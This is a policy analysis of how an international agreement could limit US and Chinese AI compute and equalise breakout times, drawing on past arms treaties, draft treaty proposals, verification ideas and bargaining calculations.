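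Giving both states a two-week rebuilding time would remove A's built-in advantage, but a head start of a few days might still be decisive. Schell's form of deterrence requires rebuilding sites that can survive an attack, so that the state that starts second can still finish. Keeping the sites secret would help protect them but would also make it harder for a rival to check that nobody had started rebuilding.

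## How did past arms treaties set limits for unequal parties?

Arms treaties have usually limited the weapons states own, not how quickly they could make more. When the parties were unequal, negotiators fixed a ratio, froze unequal numbers, or had the better-armed state destroy more weapons until both had equal numbers. None of the four treaties below made the parties equally able to expand their arsenals once the limits ended.

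| Treaty | Holdings at the start | Limits | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Capital ships kept, in tons: Britain 580,450, United States 500,650, Japan 301,320 | 525,000, 525,000 and 315,000 tons | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 |
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers: United States 1,710, Soviet Union 2,358 | The same totals | Expired in 1977, though both sides went on observing it |
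| INF Treaty, 1987 | Medium-range missiles: United States 846, Soviet Union 1,846 | Zero each | The United States withdrew in 2019 |
| START II, 1993 | Long-range warheads in 1990: United States about 10,600, Soviet Union about 10,300 | 3,000 to 3,500 each | Never took effect |

### How the naval powers agreed on 5:5:3

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan planned more capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) than they could comfortably afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference in November 1921 by proposing that they stop building, scrap many of their ships and keep their fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3.

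The ratio matched the existing fleets well, but not each country's capacity to build more ships. The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists ten ships that Japan could keep, with 60% of the tonnage of the eighteen American ones. Costlow (2022) explains in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington* that Japan accepted the ratio because the United States could build far faster. Naval leaders in Tokyo advised their chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, that Japan "cannot compete with the United States numerically". Kato thought the ratio would hold back two much stronger powers. A building race would have left Japan with an even smaller share than the treaty did.

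Japan's navy had wanted 70% of the American tonnage. According to *Japan’s Status-Driven Restraint Despite Racial Humiliation, 1921–1936* (Oh, 2025), the navy's planners assumed that an attacking fleet had to be at least 50% stronger than the defender. The American fleet would be 43% stronger than Japan's at a ratio of 10:7 and 67% stronger at 10:6. The planners' assumption therefore implied that Japan could defend itself at 10:7 but not at 10:6.

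Kato asked for limits on bases as compensation. Pell's *Memorandum of Conversation* records a later meeting at which an American official read the conference minutes aloud. In those minutes, Kato asked how he could justify 60% to his own people. He suggested that the United States stop fortifying Guam, the Philippines and Hawaii. Hughes first proposed that either country could fortify its islands after giving notice, but that the other could then cancel the whole naval agreement. In the end the three powers froze their bases on most of their Pacific islands but exempted Hawaii.

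Without bases on the way, an American fleet would reach Japan's waters weaker than when it set out. If it lost more than a tenth of its strength, it would be less than 50% stronger than Japan's fleet, and Japan would be safe by its own planners' rule. Hughes gave up little by making this concession. He believed Congress would never pay for major bases on Guam and in the Philippines in peacetime, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

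### Why Japan rejected the ratio

Japan kept to the 60% ratio for more than a decade, although some Japanese officers hated the treaty from the start. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, Vice Admiral Kato Kanji (no relation to the minister) shouted that war with America had begun. Oh argues that Japan's leaders accepted a smaller navy in exchange for recognition as a great power, and that this consensus survived even the 1924 American law that shut out Japanese immigrants. It collapsed only when the Depression discredited the government's policies as a whole.

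In 1930 a conference in London extended the limits to smaller warships. Japan was allowed almost exactly 70% of the American tonnage in these ships overall, but its ratio to the United States in heavy cruisers would fall from 72% in 1935 to a little over 60% by 1938, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi forced the treaty through over the navy's objections. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Kato Kanji's faction then drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts.

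By 1934 Japan was demanding a "common upper limit" for all three navies. Its ambassador, Saito, described the aim as the "discontinuance of the ratio system" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). Japan argued publicly that new warships and aircraft had made the old inequality unsafe. This argument had some merit, because as ships gained range, a freeze on island bases gave Japan less protection, while its capital-ship ratio stayed at 60%.

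The treaty had no formula for adjusting the ratio. A 1922 New Zealand parliamentary paper, held by the National Library of New Zealand, called the ratio "final and permanent". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* surveyed this treaty and several others and found that none specified conditions under which its limits would end. A state that outgrew its share could leave or ask the others to renegotiate.

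People disagreed at the time about how much the ratio itself mattered. A senior Japanese diplomat, Matsudaira Tsuneo, told the Americans in 1934 that the real cause of Japanese hostility to the ratio was the US immigration law, which branded the Japanese as inferior. President Franklin Roosevelt thought this was a smokescreen. Oh's account suggests that the hardliners resented the ratio and that the Depression gave them the power to act on their resentment.

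### Building around the limits

The Washington treaty capped the total tonnage of capital ships and aircraft carriers, but it let states build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons each, and all three navies did so. Japan's heavy cruisers were faster and more heavily armed than the American ones, and its navy intended them to make up for the battleships it could not have.

The treaty also let each navy keep two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped and convert them into large carriers. Japan's became the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, two of the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941. The negotiators had restricted carriers less tightly than battleships, relative to the military value carriers turned out to have.

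For years the United States did not build up to its limits, because Congress expected further treaties and did not want to waste money. The treaty ratio limited the effect of the difference in building speed for 14 years but did not reduce the difference itself, which became dangerous once the United States started to rearm. In September 1941 a Japanese government paper warned that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, and that Japan would then have to give in without a fight. By then Japan was close to Fearon's declining state.

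### SALT I and the demand for equal ceilings

SALT I, the first round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, produced a five-year agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers at unequal levels. The United States could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States started with 656 launch tubes on submarines and the Soviet Union with 740. They could increase these to 710 and 950, but only by dismantling an older launcher for each new one, so the Soviet launcher total stayed 38% higher than the American one.

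The American government had two reasons to accept this. The Soviet Union was still adding launchers, while the United States had no plans to, so a freeze restrained only the Soviet side. The United States was also ahead in weapons that the agreement did not count. It was fitting missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, which would give its main force of land-based missiles about 2,100 warheads instead of 1,100, according to the American briefing notes *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972). It also had far more long-range bombers: when the two sides counted them in 1979, the United States had 573, many of them in storage, and the Soviet Union had 156.

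Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat, objected that the visible numbers in SALT I favoured the Soviet Union. In September 1972 the Senate voted 56 to 35 to adopt his amendment, which asked the president to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The amendment did not block SALT I, but it made unequal ceilings politically very difficult for later American negotiators.

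Jackson had a good argument, because a disadvantage counted in a treaty may outlast the uncounted advantage that offsets it. From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union also put multiple warheads on its missiles, which were bigger than the American ones. Its 308 heaviest missiles could carry up to ten warheads each, or 3,080 in all, while the 550 American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three each, or 1,650. The United States stayed well ahead in warheads on submarines, but within a few years it lost the advantage that had made SALT I acceptable on land.

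SALT II, signed in 1979, set an equal ceiling of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, which would later fall to 2,250. To reach the lower limit, the Soviet Union would have had to give up about 250 of its 2,504, while the United States, which had 2,283, could have scrapped 33 old bombers. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and the treaty never took effect. Both sides broadly kept to its limits until the United States abandoned them in 1986.

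### Equal zero in the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the 1991 deadline, the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles, many of which carried three warheads, and the United States had destroyed 846.

Ronald Reagan first proposed a ban on the longer-range missiles in 1981, when the Soviet Union had hundreds of them and the United States had not yet deployed any in Europe. Soviet leaders refused to give up missiles they already had if the United States only cancelled planned ones. American missiles began to arrive in 1983, which gave Moscow something to gain from a ban. Costlow thinks Mikhail Gorbachev mattered more than the deployments, since the American approach changed little between 1983 and 1987 while the Soviet leadership changed completely. The unequal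 cuts were probably acceptable because Gorbachev wanted better relations and neither side's leaders would have to defend a lower final limit at home.

A limit of zero is also easier to check. Inspectors who find one banned missile have proved a violation, whereas under a limit of 500 they would have to count the whole force.

The treaty lasted 31 years, but both sides grew dissatisfied with it even though its limits were equal. In 2007 Vladimir Putin complained that Russia had to do without missiles that its neighbours were free to build. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also worried about China, which had never joined. The United States left on 2 August 2019 and sixteen days later tested a cruise missile from a ground launcher, at a range the treaty would have forbidden. It had kept similar missiles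 on ships throughout, so it needed only weeks to test one on land after three decades without any there. Deploying a whole force would have taken much longer.

### Warheads in storage

START II set the same warhead ceiling for the United States and Russia but would have left them with very different reserves. A missile built for several warheads can carry fewer, and its owner can store the rest and put them back later. Arms controllers use the term "upload capacity" for the number of warheads a state could put back.

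The United States planned to meet the START II limit largely by removing warheads from missiles that it would keep. Russia would have had to destroy most of its largest land-based missiles, because the treaty banned multiple warheads on land. The plans of the mid-1990s give a rough idea of the difference:

| | Missiles | Warheads removed from each | Upload capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| American submarine missiles | 336 | 3 | 1,008 |
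| American land-based missiles | 500 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Russian land-based missiles | 105 | 5 | 525 |

If both states had been at 3,500 warheads, the United States could have increased its arsenal to about 5,500 and Russia to about 4,000. Submarines could have taken on extra warheads as they returned to port, probably over some months, while refitting the silos might have taken a year or more. Russia could have matched the American total only by building new missiles, which would have taken years.

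Russian critics saw the stored American warheads as a plan for a quick breakout. American officials called them a hedge and pointed out that Russia could still make new warheads in large numbers, while the United States had closed its main plant for making their plutonium cores. A ceiling on deployed warheads covered neither the larger American reserve nor Russia's production capacity, so it did not measure either side's breakout time. The same problem would arise with AI chips if one state had more in storage and the other could make more.

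In 1997 Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed that a further treaty should include the destruction of warheads, partly to prevent a rapid build-up, but their governments never concluded that treaty. Russia's parliament approved START II in 2000 on condition that the United States kept to the treaty limiting missile defences. The United States withdrew from the missile defence treaty in June 2002, and Russia abandoned START II the next day.

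Later agreements also did not limit stored warheads. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads under its counting rules and did not require either to destroy any. It was in force from 2011 to February 2026 despite the two sides' unequal upload capacity, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Both states had missile submarines at sea that could retaliate even if the other side uploaded every warhead it had, so neither needed to match a breakout immediately. The parties to an AI agreement could accept unequal reserves in the same way only if the state with the smaller reserve could survive the other's breakout.

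### Which methods lasted?

Equal limits reached by unequal cuts have a better record than unequal limits. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years, and START I and New START, which also set equal ceilings, lasted 15 years each. The unequal Washington ratio was in force for 13 years and became a symbol of humiliation in Japan. The Senate objected to the unequal numbers in SALT I within four months, even though they were temporary and the United States was ahead in warheads.

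Four treaties are too few to show that the method of setting limits determined whether a treaty succeeded. START II had equal ceilings but failed over missile defence, while the nuclear non-proliferation treaty has lasted since 1970 despite its unequal rights. Timing may also explain why the INF Treaty's equal limits seem to have worked better than the Washington treaty's ratio. The Washington treaty was in force during the Depression and the rise of a military faction in Tokyo, whereas the INF Treaty took effect just as the Cold War was ending.

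Equal limits may also have lasted because negotiators chose them for states that were already nearly equal. The Soviet Union and the United States had almost the same number of long-range warheads in 1990, and even the INF cuts were only about two to one. The United States now has about seven times as much AI compute as China, so it would have to give up 86% of its chips to match China. None of the four treaties required the stronger state to give up so large a lead.

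## Which limits on compute could bring breakout times closer together?

Limits on compute could make two states' breakout times equal, but only if the leader kept far fewer chips than the follower, because the leader has better methods and more advanced models.

A simple formula shows how much each of these advantages matters:

breakout time = W / (A√C).

W is the distance left to the forbidden capability, A is the state's research productivity, and C is its compute. The formula uses the square root of C because Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles research speed. He did not estimate this relationship from data.

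### Five ways to set the limits

In a hypothetical example, the leader has 63 units of compute and the follower has 9, about the same ratio as between the United States and China. The leader has half as far to go, and its research is 1.5 times as productive. Without limits, the leader could break out in 6 months and the follower in 48.

| Limit | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's breakout time | Follower's breakout time |
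|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 9 | 6 months | 48 months |
| Equal cuts of 75% | 15.75 | 2.25 | 12 months | 95 months |
| Fixed ratio of 5:3 | 15 | 9 | 12 months | 48 months |
| Equal caps | 9 | 9 | 16 months | 48 months |
| Build-down to a common floor | 1 | 1 | 48 months | 143 months |
| Caps set for equal breakout times | 1 | 9 | 48 months | 48 months |

Equal percentage cuts slow both states by the same factor, so the follower still needs eight times as long as the leader to break out. Cutting each state's chips by three-quarters only doubles its breakout time, and tripling it would take a cut of 89%.

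A fixed ratio between the two states' compute stocks, like the 5:3 ratio in the Washington naval treaty, narrows the gap in breakout times if it is closer to equality than the ratio of their existing stocks. But a ratio doesn't limit total compute. Stocks of 15 and 9 units satisfy a 5:3 ratio, and so do stocks of 1,500 and 900, which would let both states break out ten times as fast.

The effect of equal caps also depends on their level. If both caps were 63 units, the leader would give up nothing and the follower could build up to the same stock. Breakout would then take the leader 6 months and the follower 18 months. This is the same three-to-one ratio as with caps of 9 units, but both states would have much less time to respond.

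To find the caps that give equal breakout times, set the two states' formulas equal. The leader's distance is 1/2 of the follower's and its productivity is 3/2 of the follower's, so

√(leader's compute / follower's compute) = (1/2) / (3/2) = 1/3.

Squaring this gives 1/9, so the leader may hold only one-ninth of the follower's compute. It must give up 62 of its 63 units while the follower keeps all of its own. At the real seven-to-one ratio of stocks, the United States would have to give up more than 98% of its AI chips.

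The fraction of the follower's compute that the leader could hold depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten times the compute made research five times as fast, as the AI Futures Project estimates, the leader could hold about a fifth. If speed were proportional to compute, it could hold a third. The other two inputs, how far each side has to go and how productive its research is, are just as uncertain. If speed grew with the square root of compute, a leader whose research was twice as productive as the follower's could hold only a sixteenth. Under the same assumption, a leader that had 80% as far to go and was 1.2 times as productive could hold almost half. Negotiators would be arguing about the size of each country's chip industry using numbers that nobody can measure well.

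### Do the times need to be equal?

Equal breakout times give the follower no more warning than a common floor does. In both cases the leader needs 48 months to break out, so the follower has that long to detect a violation and respond. The equal-time caps let the follower keep eight extra units, which shortens the leader's warning time from 143 months to 48.

The follower might still want those units for its economy, or in case the agreement collapsed. If both states started racing on the same day, the leader would finish almost eight years before the follower from the common floor, but they would finish together under the equal-time caps. Equal breakout times are therefore a reasonable goal for a government that mainly fears losing a race, while one that mainly wants time to react needs only a minimum breakout time.

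Setting a minimum breakout time would require the leader to give up much less compute. If the states agreed on a minimum of 24 months, the leader could keep 3.9 units instead of 1, and the follower could keep all 9. The leader's breakout time would then be 24 months and the follower's 48. The leader would still have to accept the lower cap, because its breakout time would otherwise be too short.

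*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a fictional scenario in which an American company has built a system that can do almost all remote work. The United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips, and China threatens war if development continues. The two governments make a mostly one-directional agreement. China checks that American development is slow, and little monitoring applies to China because it has little compute. Nothing in the agreement is meant to equalise the two countries, but it could still protect China if the monitoring works.

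The leader could also equalise breakout times by sharing what it knows. If it shared its methods, so that both parties' research was equally productive, the leader could hold a quarter of the follower's compute instead of a ninth. If it also shared its best model, equal compute caps would give equal breakout times. But like publishing research, sharing these would give the follower no additional warning.

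### Reducing the stocks

A build-down lengthens both breakout times, and having the leader cut first can make it easier for the follower to accept. If the leader halved its stock every year, it would go from 63 units to 1 in six years. The follower could keep its 9 units until the leader reached the same level, after almost three years. Both could then halve their stocks together, so the follower would never have fewer chips than the leader.

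New chip production could quickly undo cuts to existing stocks. Suppose the United States and China each cut their stock to 1 million H100-equivalents. At the output Epoch AI forecast for 2026, Nvidia's suppliers could make another million in 16 days, while Huawei would need almost 14 months. Cutting stocks without limiting chip production would leave the United States able to rebuild far faster than China, at least while Taiwan kept supplying it with chips.

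The MIRI proposal by Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's governing council cap the number of AI chips made each year, at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth for approved uses. Since AI chips typically last only a few years, a cap below replacement level would shrink stocks without anyone having to destroy working hardware. Members could normally sell each other chips, but each sale of chipmaking equipment would need the council's consensus, because a state could otherwise join, build a chip industry and then leave.

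Scher and colleagues also considered destroying existing chips and shutting down the supply chain, after which they thought a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. They decided against this because they believed inspectors could monitor the chips, and they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI. These measures might also change whether the United States or China could break out first, because that would depend on who could rebuild a chip industry sooner. China has worked for years on making every part of the supply chain at home, while the United States depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands.

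Deep cuts also make hidden chips more important. A secret stock of 100,000 chips adds 1% to a declared stock of 10 million, but it doubles a declared stock of 100,000. A lower limit on declared chips therefore requires a more thorough search for undeclared ones.

There is no agreement on how much time such cuts would gain. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed a variant that would heavily restrict the supply of compute but let research on methods continue, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years on its own. However, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow the discovery of better methods dramatically. It distinguishes caps on the number of operations a developer may use in a given period from caps on the hardware it may own. Researchers can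 respond to a hardware cap by running their chips for longer, and to a cap on operations by trying to use each operation more efficiently. In the formula, A would keep rising while C stayed fixed, and every breakout time would slowly shrink.

### Why consolidation helps

Consolidation means moving chips into a few declared and monitored sites. It lengthens breakout times without changing the number of chips either state has, because a state that wants to use its chips for a forbidden project must first seize them in view of inspectors or move them elsewhere.

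The leader in the example has all 63 units and a breakout time of 6 months. As in the first example of unequal states, its rival needs 3 months to detect a secret violation and 1 month to respond. Before consolidation, the leader could work at full speed in secret, which would leave the rival a margin of 2 months. If inspectors watch all but 1.5% of the chips after consolidation, the leader can either expel them and use every chip or use only the hidden ones. Expelling them alerts the rival on the first day and leaves it a margin of 5 months. Using only the hidden chips lengthens the leader's breakout time to 49 months. The rival's worst-case margin therefore rises from 2 months to 5, although the leader has as many chips as before.

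Seizing the chips might take only days if they are on the state's own territory, so most of the gain comes from earlier detection. Other measures can add a longer delay. Scher and colleagues point out that training currently needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a site has only slow cables, a state would have to rewire it before starting a large training run. Inspectors might also be able to switch off the chips remotely, once a secure way to do so has been developed. A state that carried the chips away would need another data centre, which could take four months or more to build. Plan A would go further and place each country's data centres abroad.

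Consolidation may work better on the leader than on the follower, because China has spread its chips more thinly than the United States and holds more smuggled ones. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. If the follower in the example managed to hide 15% of its stock, it could break out secretly in a little over ten years, compared with more than 32 years if it hid only 1.5%. Hiding more would bring its breakout time closer to the leader's 49 months, but by weakening the agreement.

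### MIRI's limits

The MIRI proposal combines consolidation with limits on training. The limits are the same for every country, but they leave the total stocks unequal.

| What the proposal covers | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Forbidden above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; needs approval and monitoring above 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | Forbidden above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
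| Clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents | In declared, monitored sites within 120 days |
| Transfers of chips | At least 14 days' notice, and approval |
| New chips | Tracked from the factory; no production where monitoring is impossible |

The ban on large training runs would set a limit below the compute used to train frontier models in 2025. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Anyone can download many of these models, so the proposal would let people keep using them but not train them much further.

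The number 16 follows from the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculated that 16 H100s could perform 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore do small training runs, but a forbidden one would be impractical.

For a government with a national stock, the same limit is very low. China's roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents could nominally perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations in nine minutes, and a thousand times as many in under a week. Real training runs take longer because no single run could use every chip efficiently. Even so, either China or the United States would have enough compute to break the limit on the day it decided to. Nearly all of the protection against an open breakout comes from the inspectors in the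 data centres and from the other members' response when those inspectors raise the alarm.

The limits would also have to fall as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, about five H100-equivalents could do after one year what 16 could do at the start. After three years, a single chip would be more than enough. The head of the agreement's technical body could therefore change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

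Versions of the proposal differ on who approves training. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the same thresholds and 16-chip limit as the later one. A new international agency would review training runs between the two thresholds, and a run could go ahead if the agency did not answer within 30 days. In the later version, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. This gives the follower a veto over the leader's training, which improves the follower's security more than another few thousand chips would.

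### Plan A's shares and reserves

Plan A would bring the American and Chinese breakout times close together while making both very short. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's domestic rules would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell their chips. Astral Codex Ten also says the technology for monitoring the data centres would take one or two years to get ready.

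The plan has no common cap on compute. It sets a ceiling on how capable models may be, and both countries raise it at the same rate and at the same time. If developers in both countries reach the ceiling, they have the same distance left to go. Because companies must publish their research, their methods should become similar too. That leaves compute as the main difference, and it shrinks as well:

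| Share of compute | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| In reserve, at the shares from before the deal | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Forethought gives these figures in a footnote to its critique of the plan. With American and Chinese compute at a ratio of 35 to 20, American research would be only about 1.3 times as fast as Chinese research if speed grows with the square root of compute, or 1.5 times as fast by the AI Futures Project's own estimate. But nearly equal breakout times would not reassure either state if both were less than a day, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies for 2040. Inspectors would also have many more places to watch, because other countries would hold 45% of the compute.

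The reserves are there in case the agreement collapses. If the two sides then destroyed each other's data centres, only these chips in "cold storage" would survive, and the American advantage in compute would return from less than two to one to ten to one. The United States would therefore not have permanently given up its lead in chips by signing. If the reserves were no larger than the stocks each country had before the deal, the collapse would also wipe out the 10,000-fold growth in compute that had made a breakout so fast.

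This arrangement would put China at a disadvantage. Forethought observes that destroying the data centres would probably reduce China's chance of winning a later race, since its share of the surviving compute would be much smaller. If the United States cheated, China might therefore prefer to keep its data centres and race. A reserve in proportion to the 2040 shares would remove that disincentive, but the United States would lose its insurance. In either case, inspectors would have to guard the reserves, because a state planning a breakout would want a large stock of idle chips.

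### Could an agreement limit breakout time itself?

All these designs limit chips or training in the hope that breakout times will be long enough. A proposal from September 2026 would instead choose a breakout time first, of at least two to three years, and then set the limits on models and chips to match. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran deal similarly chose a breakout time of one year. The proposal would forbid AI systems that can improve themselves without human help or that can help someone carry out a biological attack.

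The choice of two to three years allows for error. The aim is to be confident of at least one year, because governments and international organisations react slowly. They would still have time to act if an estimated three years turned out to be one, but might not if the estimate was one year and the real figure was four months.

Since a stronger model and a larger stock of chips both shorten a breakout, the agreement could allow more chips to a party with a weaker model. The proposal gives a rough example in which OpenAI's GPT-6 with a certain number of chips might have the same breakout time as Anthropic's weaker Claude Fable 5.0 with twice as many. By the square-root rule, doubling the chips makes research 1.41 times as fast. The breakout times are therefore equal only if a state starting from Fable 5.0 has 1.41 times as much work left, after allowing for how much each model helps with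 research. If ten times the compute instead makes research five times as fast, both figures become 1.62.

The limits would change with circumstances. If someone leaked a better training method, the authority might order developers to delete their strongest permitted models. If someone released a powerful model for anyone to download, deleting other copies would no longer help, so the authority would reduce the number of chips each developer could hold. The proposal's author thought AI might be only one or two years from full self-improvement and favoured deleting GPT-6 and Anthropic's best models immediately.

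For unequal states, this approach has a clear advantage over equal caps because a single minimum would apply to everyone but allow each state a different combination of models and chips. The leader would face a tighter chip limit because it has the stronger model, and it would be allowed more chips if it gave up that model. However, its developers would keep what they learned from building the model, and they could probably train a replacement much faster than the original.

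Breakout time would be much harder to measure for AI than it was for Iran's nuclear program. Engineers know how much enriched uranium a bomb needs and how much work a centrifuge does, so they could estimate Iran's breakout time from inspectors' counts. Inspectors could also count AI chips, and they could roughly gauge research productivity by timing a state's researchers and models on a set of tasks, although the state might perform badly on purpose to be allowed more chips. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how much more progress a breakout would require. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but settled for limits on training compute because no one can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

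Forecasts give a sense of how large the error could be. Scher and colleagues cite experts' median dates of 2028 to 2033 for AI that automates AI research, or about one to seven years away. If the leader could build such AI in one year with its present chips, it would have to give up 75% of them to bring its breakout time to two years, and 89% to bring it to three. If it needed seven years, it would not have to give up any. Respectable experts would support both estimates, and each government would probably choose the forecast that let it keep more chips.

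*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* describes a similar dilemma in deciding when to relax a limit. The conditions that best capture the danger are generally the hardest to verify, while a simple number is easy to check but may not reflect the danger. The Iran deal handled this by limiting centrifuges and kilograms of uranium in its text, while negotiators used a one-year breakout time as the target for choosing those limits. An AI agreement could likewise set limits on chips and training runs that inspectors can check, and the parties could regularly recalculate how much time the limits provide. If they could not agree on a new estimate, the old limits would stay in force, even if better methods had already made them too loose.

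## Would both the stronger and the weaker state sign?

An agreement that freezes the two countries' current positions would keep China second, while the United States would lose its lead under one that brings them level. Each government might therefore refuse the version the other wants, even if either version would make both countries safer than no agreement. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, wrote before the September 2026 talks that a deal requires mutual self-interest, not mutual trust.

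A simple calculation shows how much room for a deal there might be. Suppose, as in Gan's game, that the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 60% in a race and 90% under an agreement. Suppose also that each state cares only about its share of control over advanced AI if there is no catastrophe. Leaving out the cost of monitoring, which Gan includes, a state will sign if

90% × its share under the agreement ≥ 60% × the share it expects from a race.

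Each state will therefore settle for two-thirds of what it expects from racing. If the United States expects 80%, it needs at least 53%. If China expects 50%, which is more than the Americans think it should, it needs at least 33%. China would reject an 80:20 freeze and the United States would narrowly reject an equal split, but both would sign at 60:40. If each expected 80%, they would need 107% between them, and no division would satisfy both.

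### China and second place

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently second.

Chinese reactions to American calls for a slowdown fit this view. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI echoed him. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who saw the calls as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that fast-improving Chinese models had made American companies nervous, and he predicted that "no company will actually slow down". Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge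 investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, criticised "fear-mongering".

Global Times generally follows the government's line, and the experts it quoted work on trade and telecoms, so the article is better evidence of the official position than of what Chinese AI scientists think. An American columnist heard a similar view in private, according to Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*. When he mentioned US-Soviet nuclear coordination at a meeting in Beijing, his counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

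Chinese experts have been less specific about what they would accept. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher quoted by Qi, called for coordination among major economies but proposed no limits. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which has Chinese co-authors, covers how to check an agreement but not how many chips each side should have.

*What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) suggests that Beijing's position reflects current geopolitics and may shift if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. In the calculation above, if China came to believe that a race had only a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the smallest share it would accept would fall from 33% to 17%, low enough for it to sign even the 80:20 freeze. A time limit might also help, since Japan accepted an inferior naval ratio for over a decade before rejecting it.

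### What the United States would give up

American officials mostly object to losing the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the country would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium. Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be accountable for what they build but thought it important to stay ahead. Trump has shown no interest in slowing down, according to Leicht and Singer.

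*Trump Should Judge Every Deal With China by One Question* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, turns this attitude into a rule. It argues that the president should judge every deal by whether it strengthens or weakens China's most strategically important industries, especially relative to America's. By that rule, the United States should refuse any agreement that narrows the gap, even one that makes both countries safer.

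In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants to slow AI development while keeping the American lead, and thinks this is possible if the slowdown is coordinated. He proposes three steps: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

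But as *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains, Amodei also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. With a lead of about seven months, the United States could not gain a year or two by itself. It would need either China's cooperation or the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to get from tighter controls. Amodei's limit may be a little too strict, because China would slow down too and might need about a year to catch up. But a pause that long would use up the whole lead.

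In an illustrative estimate by the AI Futures Project, the United States acting alone might cut the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% through regulation that kept it ahead of China. Washington could then tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones, or relax them if China sped up. The two governments could begin this way without signing anything, but each would need to know what the other was doing.

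In November, Amodei again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also asked Congress to pass three bills on chip controls (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). An offer to cooperate on safety while keeping China short of chips is close to what the experts in Global Times call containment.

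Plan A has the opposite problem, because it would strengthen China in both compute and methods. Forethought thinks China would probably also reach the frontier of chip technology, an advantage it would keep even if the deal collapsed and both countries fell back on their reserve chips. Forethought fears a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator. It would like to see versions that preserve more of the current balance, but China would have less reason to sign them.

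### Would a guaranteed tie bring China in?

The AI Futures Project expects China to want a deal because it would otherwise lose. In the project's scenario, the United States has a large lead in both AI and compute by 2029, and its compute advantage widens that lead. Plan A would offer China an enforced tie instead.

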